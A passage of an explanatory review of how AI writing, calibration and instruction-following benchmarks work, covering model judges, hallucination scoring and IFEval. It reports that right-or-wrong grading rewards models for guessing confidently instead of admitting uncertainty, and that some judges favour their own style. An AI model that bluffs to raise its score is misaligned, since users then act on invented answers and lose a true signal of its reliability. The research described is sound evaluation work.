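Preference leaderboards collect lay opinions in far greater numbers. But a vote on Chatbot Arena covers the whole answer, so voters may reward length and neat formatting along with content. In August 2024 the team behind the site introduced a correction called style control. It adds the differences in style to the formula that turns votes into ratings. With length alone, the formula is:

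$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{1 - P(A \text{ beats } B)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma z$$

The β values are the strengths of the two models, and *z* is how much longer A's answer is than B's, in standard deviations. The procedure estimates both the strengths and γ, the effect of length, from the votes. If γ were 0.25 and the models were equally strong, A's answer would win about 56% of votes when *z* is 1. The full version has similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. The corrected ranking uses only the β values, which estimate how the models would have done if their answers had matched in style.

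Length mattered much more than formatting. Some small models with long, heavily formatted answers, such as GPT-4o mini, fell in the corrected ranking. The site later made this ranking its default.

Correcting for length removes the average advantage of longer answers, even when a particular answer deserved it. If people vote for longer answers partly because they explain more, models that explain well lose some of the credit. The correction also doesn't account for whether an answer is in a sensible order or stresses the right point. It makes the votes a fairer measure of overall preference, but they still don't measure writing separately from content.

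### Model judges

Chakrabarty and Dhillon paid $75 for every ten comparisons of writing quality. Most writing benchmarks avoid this cost by using a language model as the judge. Two datasets test whether these judges agree with people.

In *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), the judge reads two stories that people wrote for the same prompt on a Reddit forum and has to pick the one that got more upvotes. The test has 2,480 pairs. Fein and colleagues kept only stories with at least ten upvotes and pairs with a clear gap in upvotes. They also required the winner to be the more recent story, so that its lead could not come from having had more time to collect votes.

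In 65% of the raw pairs, the more popular story was the longer one. The researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner. A judge they trained on unfiltered data usually chose the longer story. Judges can therefore learn from human votes to prefer longer writing, so the padded answer about the disk drive might well beat the clear one.

Model judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position, such as coming first. Fein and colleagues showed the judges each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so a judge that always chose the first story would score 50%. The best off-the-shelf judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time. Small open models scored 56% to 60%, and the best judges the team trained for the task scored 78%.

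WritingPreferenceBench is harder for model judges. Ying, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, had 20 models write in eight genres, in English and Chinese, and removed answers with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or departures from the prompt. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. In each of the test's 1,800 pairs, the scores differ by at least one point, and at least two of three annotators agreed on which piece was better. Fourteen model judges picked the better piece only 53.9% of the time on average. OpenAI's o3, at high reasoning effort, picked it in 48.1% of the English pairs.

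Ying and colleagues conclude that today's methods mainly teach models to detect errors rather than recognise good style. This may be right, but some models scored well above the average. Doubao 1.5 Pro, a ByteDance model, got 68.7% on 1,200 English pairs, far above chance, and one specialised reward model reached 81.8% in English. The paper's abstract gives 81.8% as the figure for all the reward models that reason before scoring, but the other two such models got 56.8% and 62.5%. The pairs are also less well matched for length than the design suggests, because the preferred English pieces varied about three times as much in length as the rejected ones.

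A model judge may also favour text that resembles its own. Gutierrez and colleagues mention this self-preference, along with position bias, as a known weakness of model judges. It matters most when a judge ranks its own developer's model against a rival's. Showing the answers in both orders doesn't correct self-preference, so a careful tester would use judges from several companies and check whether each one favours models from its own company.

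Shaib and colleagues also tested judges on slop. Using the same guide as the editors, GPT-5 called 8% of texts slop, compared with about 35% for the editors, and its agreement with them was no better than chance. When GPT-5 searched for one fault at a time, it did about as well as flagging news articles at random. It marked something in 80% of the articles, and the editors had also marked something in about 81% of those, but they had marked something in 82% of all the articles. Shaib and colleagues also cite a 2026 study in which reward models gave too much weight to length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

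### Benchmarks that rank models as writers

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) has 1,239 tasks in six areas, including law, finance, literature and advertising. Some tasks come with source documents thousands of words long. For each task, a model writes five criteria. A judge marks the answer from 1 to 10 on each, and the score is the average.

Five annotators compared two answers to each of 300 tasks and could call them equal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the annotators 87% of the time when it used criteria written for each task, but only 65% when it used one fixed list for every task. Wu and colleagues also trained a small, cheap model to apply the task-specific criteria, and it agreed with the annotators 83% of the time.

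The ranking that the small judge produced is odd, however:

| Model | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.55 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after training on writing samples | 8.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after training on writing samples | 8.49 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 8.16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.71 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, before this training | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before this training | 6.35 |

The two small models had trained on 12,000 writing samples selected by the judge. That selection seems to explain little of their high scores, because training on all 24,000 samples worked almost as well (8.46 and 8.45). Either brief training lets a small model write nearly as well as the best ones, or the judge gives high scores to a style that is easy to copy. The second explanation seems more likely, although a different writing benchmark gave similar results.

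EQ-Bench Creative Writing, run by Samuel Paech, focuses on fiction. According to Wu and colleagues, EQ-Bench has 241 short story prompts built from templates, with no requirements for style, format or length. In the 2025 version of the leaderboard, a Claude model scores each piece against a rubric and then compares pieces in pairs. Paech shows the model each pair in both orders and cuts long pieces to a maximum length, which should reduce the effects of position and length, but the ranking still depends on one model's preferences.

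Later benchmarks try to give the grader more information. *HoWToBench* (2026) has models complete a text, write from detailed guidance or write freely, and supplies a reference text by a human expert for each task. A reference can help a grader judge order and emphasis, although a good answer may look nothing like it. *From Coarse to Fine* (2026) separates the requirements of a writing task, such as tone, audience and the facts to include. It also describes Arena-Write, which ranks models by how often they beat strong baselines on 100 tasks from real users.

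### Stock phrases and sameness

A grader that reads one answer at a time can't do much to judge originality, because a phrase is only stale if many others have used it. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, therefore collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the similarity between pairs of answers as the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

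$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, while answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, and most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

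*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that a similarity of 0.8 is less striking than it looks, because two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even when their ideas differ. In Jiang and colleagues' data, pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all same-request pairs were above 0.8, under a setting meant to increase variety. So the models do repeat themselves, but a good part of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

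Neither team measured how varied people's answers are. The comparison of time to a river goes back to Heraclitus, and people might choose it as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Their tests of 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI still found very similar answers. Of 750 metaphors about time, 604 used a river. Across twelve topics, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that could be classified. This fell to about 35% when the prompt asked the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery or to avoid what other models would say, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. A benchmark for originality would therefore have to fix the wording of each request, collect many answers to it and compare them with answers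 known to be written by people.

### If taste varies, is a score possible?

People like different kinds of writing, so perhaps no single score can show which model writes best. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compare each of 500 pairs, and found plenty of disagreement. On some pairs, opinion was spread almost evenly. Model judges' ratings tracked the average human rating less closely on answers that people disagreed about.

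But readers agree about faults more than this suggests. The copy-editors marked many of the same passages even when they disagreed about the overall label. In the companion to Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, two of three trained readers independently objected to the same metaphor involving uncooked spaghetti. Fein and colleagues cite a 1982 psychology study in which expert writers agreed closely in ranking poems and prose.

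Some apparent differences in taste also arise because texts serve different purposes. Shaib and colleagues found that editors called news articles slop mainly for padding, irrelevance, bias and poor tone or organisation, but short answers to queries mainly for factual errors and bad structure. *WritingBench* reports higher agreement when task-specific criteria are used, which also suggests that standards depend on purpose. A benchmark can account for this by stating who the text is for and what that reader needs to do with it.

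Taste matters more once two pieces are both clear, accurate and suited to their reader. Choosing between them on voice or originality depends on whose taste counts, and a single score doesn't show whose taste was used. It would be more informative to report the faults separately and give the share of each group of readers that preferred each piece. In Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study, trained writers and lay readers disagreed about the prompted models, and reporting a single winner would have concealed this.

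### The models of late 2026

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 and 2025. Newer models may well write better, but none of these studies ranks Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 as writers. High scores on other benchmarks don't show that a model writes well, and users have complained about GPT-6.2 Astra's explanations. Claude Opus 5.5's narrow lead on AA-Briefcase can't be attributed to its prose, because the judge evaluates the whole result.

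The newest models may also be better judges of writing. GPT-5, which did poorly at recognising slop, dates from August 2025. To show that its successors can replace human readers, someone would have to test them against editors again, on texts from current models, because the faults editors notice may have changed too.

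## Does a benchmark show whether a model knows when it may be wrong?

A reader can spot padding in a single answer, but not an invented date, which looks just like a real one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew the date. They asked three times and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai was born in autumn.

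A model can warn its user that it may be wrong by attaching a confidence to its answer, such as "about 60% sure", or by abstaining, for example with "I don't know". The standard tests give no credit for either, but some newer tests measure one or the other.

### Calibration and discrimination

A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it answers with 80% confidence, just as it rains on 30% of the days when a good forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

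The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The tester sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on) and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n*_b is the number in bin *b*, acc_b is the share of those that are correct, and conf_b is their average confidence. If a bin holds 20 of 100 answers, and their average confidence is 90% but only 70% are correct, the bin adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the error. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

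The ECE changes somewhat with the choice of bins. The Brier score, which a meteorologist proposed in 1950, needs none:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (q_i - y_i)^2$$

For each answer, *q*ᵢ is the stated confidence and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower Brier score is better. If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

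Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a model can flag its mistakes. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and gives every answer with 60% confidence. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. It lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The model that always states 60% has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

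Another model might also get 60 of 100 questions right, but state 90% confidence on 60 questions and 15% on the other 40. If it gets 54 of the first group and 6 of the second right, its ECE is also zero, but its AUROC is 0.88 and its Brier score is 0.105, compared with 0.24 for the constant model. A user who double-checked only the 40 low-confidence answers would catch 34 of the 40 mistakes.

### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

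Models are bound to be unsure of some facts. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Many facts in the text follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict another person's. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such facts at this stage must be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can avoid these errors by abstaining, which raises the question of why later training doesn't teach it to.

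Their explanation is the grading of the tests on which developers want to do well:

1. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know".
2. If the model's best answer has a chance *p* of being right, giving that answer earns *p* points on average. Abstaining earns 0.
3. A guess therefore never does worse than "I don't know", and it does better if it has any chance at all. Even a random date has one chance in 365 of being the right birthday.
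4. If two models have the same knowledge, and one admits when it is unsure while the other always guesses, the guesser scores higher.
5. Developers train for higher scores and keep the versions that score best, so they end up favouring models that guess.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute. The last step is a claim about how companies train, which the paper supports mainly by showing how common this kind of grading is. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks:

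| Benchmark | What it tests | Grading | Right-or-wrong grading? | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | Yes | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge in 14 subjects | Multiple choice | Yes | None |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | Program checks each instruction | Yes, then combined | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Model compares with reference | Yes | None |
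| WildBench | Requests from real users | Model judge with rubric | No | Partial |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning puzzles | Multiple choice or exact match | Yes | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Model compares with reference | Yes | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning about stories | Multiple choice | Yes | None |
| SWE-bench | Software repair | Software tests | Yes | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | Multiple choice or comparison with reference | Yes | None |

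WildBench is the only exception, but even its rubric may score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer that contains invented facts. Web search doesn't change the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores higher than an abstention whenever the search finds nothing useful.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose to add a confidence target, *t*, to the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then:

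$$p - (1 - p)\,\frac{t}{1 - t}$$

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model scores best by following the instruction. With *t* at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, the penalties are 1, 3 and 9 points. (The paper misprints the 3 as 2.) Setting *t* to 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Suppose models P and Q take the same 100 questions. P answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Q gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on 40.

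| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 55% |
| Score at *t* = 0.5 | 20 | 50 |
| Score at *t* = 0.75 | −60 | 40 |
| Score at *t* = 0.9 | −300 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 11% |

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those where it abstained. The rate is 40 out of 40 for P and 5 out of 45 for Q.

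P is more accurate than Q but does worse on every other measure. P and Q could be the same model under different instructions. In that case, making Q guess on the 40 questions it skipped would add 5 right answers and 35 wrong ones. Those guesses raise the total only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than a seventh of a point, which corresponds to a target of 12.5%. P is the better choice only for someone willing to act on an answer that has a one-in-eight chance of being right.

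Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. Earlier versions of the American SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Answering therefore raised a student's expected score only if they were more than 20% confident, so blind guessing gained nothing on average.

The newer parts of the proposal are stating the target in the instructions and including targets in mainstream benchmarks. Without a stated target, the model has to guess the penalty, and either a cautious or a bold strategy could be best depending on its size. Mainstream benchmarks matter because a company gains little if its model does well on one hallucination test but loses ground on nine accuracy tests. These benchmarks have not changed much so far. OpenAI's September 2026 table for GPT-6 Astra still reported GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam as plain accuracy.

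### AA-Omniscience

The best-known test that penalises wrong answers is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded or revised those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without web search or other tools. They are instructed to answer only if confident and told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

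One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A model judge marks "24.8" correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect, and counts an admission of uncertainty as not attempted. The overall score is called the Omniscience Index:

$$\text{Index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}}$$

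The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% confident. But Jackson and colleagues don't describe any numerical threshold in the instructions. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will skip many questions when answering them would have raised its index.

When the test appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate, at 36%, but had the highest score, 4.8, because it guessed less. General ability did not predict the results well. Llama 3.1 405B, an older open model, scored better than newer models such as Kimi K2 Thinking that beat it on most other tests.

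Scores have since risen a great deal. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy and the result was *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. But the leading models differ widely in how often they guess. In October, Artificial Analysis reported hallucination rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

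These percentages cover only the questions a model did not get right, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were wrong. If it got 75% of the questions right, for example, the rate would apply to the other 25%, and about 15% of all questions would have wrong answers. A model with low accuracy can also have a low rate and still give more wrong answers than right ones. At the 2025 launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a fairly low rate of 26%, but it answered only 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% incorrectly.

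The index has the opposite weakness, because a model that knows enough can score well despite often guessing. Fable's accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it did not get right. That is a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence target of 90%, Fable's score would fall from 67 to about −29. Gemini 4 Argon would then score higher, at about −9, even if it had got only 20% of the questions right. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable, which might abstain more if the instructions mentioned a 9-point penalty. Even so, Fable's lead depends on a penalty that is low for a clinic, where a confident mistake can do far more harm than a missing answer.

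### ConfidenceBench

AA-Omniscience records whether a model answers, but not how sure it is. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models to state a probability with every answer. Their benchmark, ConfidenceBench, has 200 private multiple-choice questions with four options each, in four groups of 50:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug over.
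- Calculations in which one slip gives a plausible wrong answer.
- Exact recall, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- Questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

Each of the 15 models answered all the questions three times. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question. The main measure is the Brier score. Someone who picked letters at random and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse.

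Scoring worse than random guessing is less damning than it sounds, because a guesser who is wrong three quarters of the time and states 25% confidence has small squared errors. A model that is right 67% of the time and always states 67% would score 0.22, worse than the guesser, despite perfect calibration. A fairer comparison for each model is the score it would get by always stating its overall accuracy *p*, which is *p*(1 − *p*). The last column below gives this figure. The bottom five models are the ones that did worse than random guessing.

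| Test taker | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
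| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave some useful information about their mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 gave almost none, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done much better by giving the same number every time.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That particular claim rests on very little, since Claude Opus 4.6 comes first only in the unrounded scores and both models varied more than that from run to run. The comparison with their own accuracy gives it better support, because Opus improved on that figure by about twice as much as Gemini did. The clearest case is further down the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost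 equally accurate, but their Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.213.

Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better, as Flash-Lite shows. The volunteer did about as well as the two best models, but one person can't represent people in general. Results on 200 questions of such unusual kinds may not predict how confident a model will be during legal research or a long conversation.

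### What training does to confidence

Pretraining tends to produce good calibration. It penalises a model more heavily the less probability the model gave to the text that came next, and this penalty is a proper scoring rule. If making all the model's favoured answers slightly more or less probable would reduce the penalty, training would not be finished. Kalai and colleagues reprint a chart from OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report that fits this account. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities that the pretrained model gave to the letters A to D matched its accuracy well. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces whatever earned a reward.

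Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the effect of the reward directly. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. One version of the training rewarded only correct answers. The other used a reward based on the Brier score, where *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *q* is the stated confidence:

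$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A model can avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence, but it then earns 0. An answer with a chance *p* of being right, stated with confidence *p*, earns *p*² on average, so the model still does best by choosing its most probable answer. Not all proper scoring rules have this feature. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn about −0.19 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

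| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correct answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the ordinary reward, the ECE equals the error rate in both settings and the AUROC is 0.50, as they would be for a model that claims complete certainty every time. On HotpotQA, the model's calibration still improved over the pretrained model's because it was right more often. On the six other tests, its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse. This is good evidence, at least in a small model, for the weakest step in Kalai and colleagues' argument, that right-or-wrong rewards can teach a model to stop expressing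 uncertainty. The honest-confidence reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point.

Even after this training, the ECE on unfamiliar tests was still large, at 0.21. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason. Before this kind of training, three open models gave fewer than 5% of their answers with a confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels a model states, so a model that almost never states 20% is rarely rewarded for it, even when 20% would have earned a higher reward. After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, one model's accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

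Wang and colleagues therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning that showed the model examples across the whole range of confidence. On eight general reasoning tests outside the training subject, this cut the ECE from 0.31 to 0.18 and raised the AUROC slightly, from 0.69 to 0.71. Used without reinforcement learning, the extra stage lowered the ECE on those tests from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61. The model's average confidence matched its accuracy more closely, but its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. A company that advertised only the improved ECE would mislead users.

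Training can also change how often a frontier model guesses. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The firm doesn't explain how OpenAI achieved this, but the drop shows that a company can reduce guessing even while the main benchmarks reward it. The later figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from the harder version of the test, so it doesn't necessarily mean that this model guesses more than GPT-6 Astra.

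### Can a model abstain too much?

The easiest way for a model to avoid hallucinating is to decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a calculator and a small database of answers would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. On AA-Omniscience, a model that always abstained would have an index of 0, which would have ranked fourth out of 37 at launch. Every model tested then attempted at least 42% of the questions. But in September 2026, the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that would be a poor choice for answering factual questions.

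A hallucination rate should therefore always appear beside an accuracy figure. The two figures together still can't show whether a model skipped questions it could have answered, but a tester could check by asking those questions again and requiring a guess. Q got only 5 of its 40 skipped questions right when forced to answer, so it was right to abstain at any target above 12.5%. If it had got 30 right, it would have lost 20 points by abstaining at a target of 50%.

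The tester also has to check why a model declined. In ConfidenceBench, several models refused to quote words from famous books because of copyright rather than uncertainty. The benchmark treated each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. GPT-5 Nano declined almost 19% of all questions, so its score depends heavily on that rule.

Other questions can't be answered however much a model knows, perhaps because they leave out a necessary fact, so the only correct response is to abstain. AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark, collects many kinds of unanswerable question. According to a summary of its results by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, training models to reason at length can make them worse at abstaining and lead them to invent answers confidently. This fits what Damani and colleagues found with ordinary rewards, although both results come from models that are now old.

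"I don't know" is also a crude way to express doubt. If someone asks a clinic's chatbot about chest pain, two possible explanations and a question about other symptoms would help more than a confident diagnosis or a refusal. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't credit hedges or follow-up questions, and that it treats small and large errors alike. A rubric could credit those responses and penalize large errors more, but the result would again depend on the judge.

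### Does stated confidence only follow the prompt?

A model that writes "90%" may be reporting its chance of being right, or it may be producing the kind of number the instructions seem to call for. In ConfidenceBench's instructions, 25 means guessing randomly among the four options. On the unanswerable questions, the best models mostly stated 25% even though they were right more often than that, so they may have copied the number from the instructions. ffrench-Constant and colleagues accept that the benchmark's scores partly reflect how models follow the prompt.

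Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, asked small open models the same questions under 11 framings that encouraged different levels of confidence. On some questions, changing the framing moved a model's stated confidence from below 25% to above 75%.

This is a serious problem for calibration, since a different prompt could raise or lower all the stated confidence levels and change the ECE. It is less of a problem for discrimination, because every question in ConfidenceBench came with the same instructions. Those instructions can't explain why Claude Opus 4.6 tended to state higher confidence when it was right than when it was wrong, so its stated confidence must have reflected some information about its chance of being right.

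Models may hold more information about their own accuracy than they report. Miao and Ungar had models answer each question 50 times to measure their accuracy, then looked for a pattern in their internal activity that predicted it. In Qwen2.5-7B, a simple weighted sum of the activity correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence. A second weighted sum predicted the confidence it stated when asked, but the two sets of weights were almost unrelated (cosine similarity below 0.04). When the model had to solve the problem and rate itself in the same reply, the patterns for confidence and accuracy pointed in opposite directions (−0.63). Adjusting the model's internal activity so that its stated confidence followed the accuracy signal reduced calibration errors by a factor of four to seven.

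The models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and the weighted sum may partly detect which questions are hard for any model. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can state its confidence poorly even when it has usable information about whether its answers are right, so a bad score on ConfidenceBench doesn't prove that a model lacks that information. The distinction makes little difference to someone who sees only the text.

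Testers can use confidence targets to check a model's calibration without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage. They give the model the same questions with targets of 50%, 75% and 90%. If it can judge its own chances of being right, it should abstain more as the target rises, and the share of its remaining answers that are right should exceed the target. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it. A company choosing between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon could run the check on a few hundred of its own questions, setting the target according to how much harm a wrong answer would do.

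## Do instruction-following tests show that a model will do what it was asked?

Even a correct and well-calibrated answer is little help to someone who asked for something else. Take a swimming teacher who gives a chatbot the welcome email for an adult class. The second paragraph reads:

> Participants must attend a safety briefing at 6:45. Bring goggles. The first session covers submersion and floating in the shallow pool.

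The teacher asks the chatbot to rewrite this paragraph for a nervous beginner in under 60 words, to mention the lifeguard, and to change nothing else. The request contains four kinds of demand:

| Demand | In the teacher's request | How a tester could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit and checkable | Under 60 words, mention the lifeguard | A program counts words and searches for "lifeguard" |
| Explicit, but needing judgement | For a nervous beginner | A person or a model judge reads the paragraph |
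| Unstated but evident | Readers still need to know when to arrive | Someone has to think of it before grading |
| Limit on scope | Change nothing else | A program compares the other paragraphs before and after |

### Instructions that a program can check

The best-known test, IFEval, covers only explicit, checkable instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted a test that didn't need human graders or model judges. They left out instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because there is no clear standard for judging them. They kept 25 types that a short program can verify, including word limits, required keywords and a ban on commas, and wrote 541 prompts, each with one or more of these instructions.

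One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, where and when, and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample answer gives John Gamgee, London and 1876. The program checks only the word limit, so an answer with the wrong name, place or year would also pass if it stayed within the limit.

Even simple checks can go wrong. If the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the last five words in bold, a program searching for the exact text records a failure because of the formatting marks. IFEval therefore reports two scores. The strict score uses the answer as it stands. For the loose score, the program also checks versions without the bold and italic marks, without the first line, without the last line, and with every combination of these changes. It counts the instruction as followed if any of the eight versions passes. This prevents failures caused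 by harmless openings such as "Sure, here it is", but it can also pass an answer that is over the word limit until the program removes a line.

In November 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of individual instructions under strict scoring, but it followed every instruction in only 76.9% of prompts, which is the relevant figure for a user who needs all of them followed.

Now suppose that the swimming teacher gets this paragraph back:

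> There's no need to worry! Very few beginners get into serious trouble, and our lifeguard is ready to pull you out. You will put your face under water and float in the shallow pool. You should have goggles with you and arrive a little before seven.

The new paragraph has 39 words and mentions the lifeguard, and the rest of the email is unchanged, so it passes every check that a program could make. But a nervous beginner will now imagine being pulled out of the water. The paragraph also leaves out the safety briefing, so someone who arrives at 6:55 will miss it. The teacher didn't say to keep the briefing's time because nobody would expect to need to.

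### Unfamiliar constraints, and more of them

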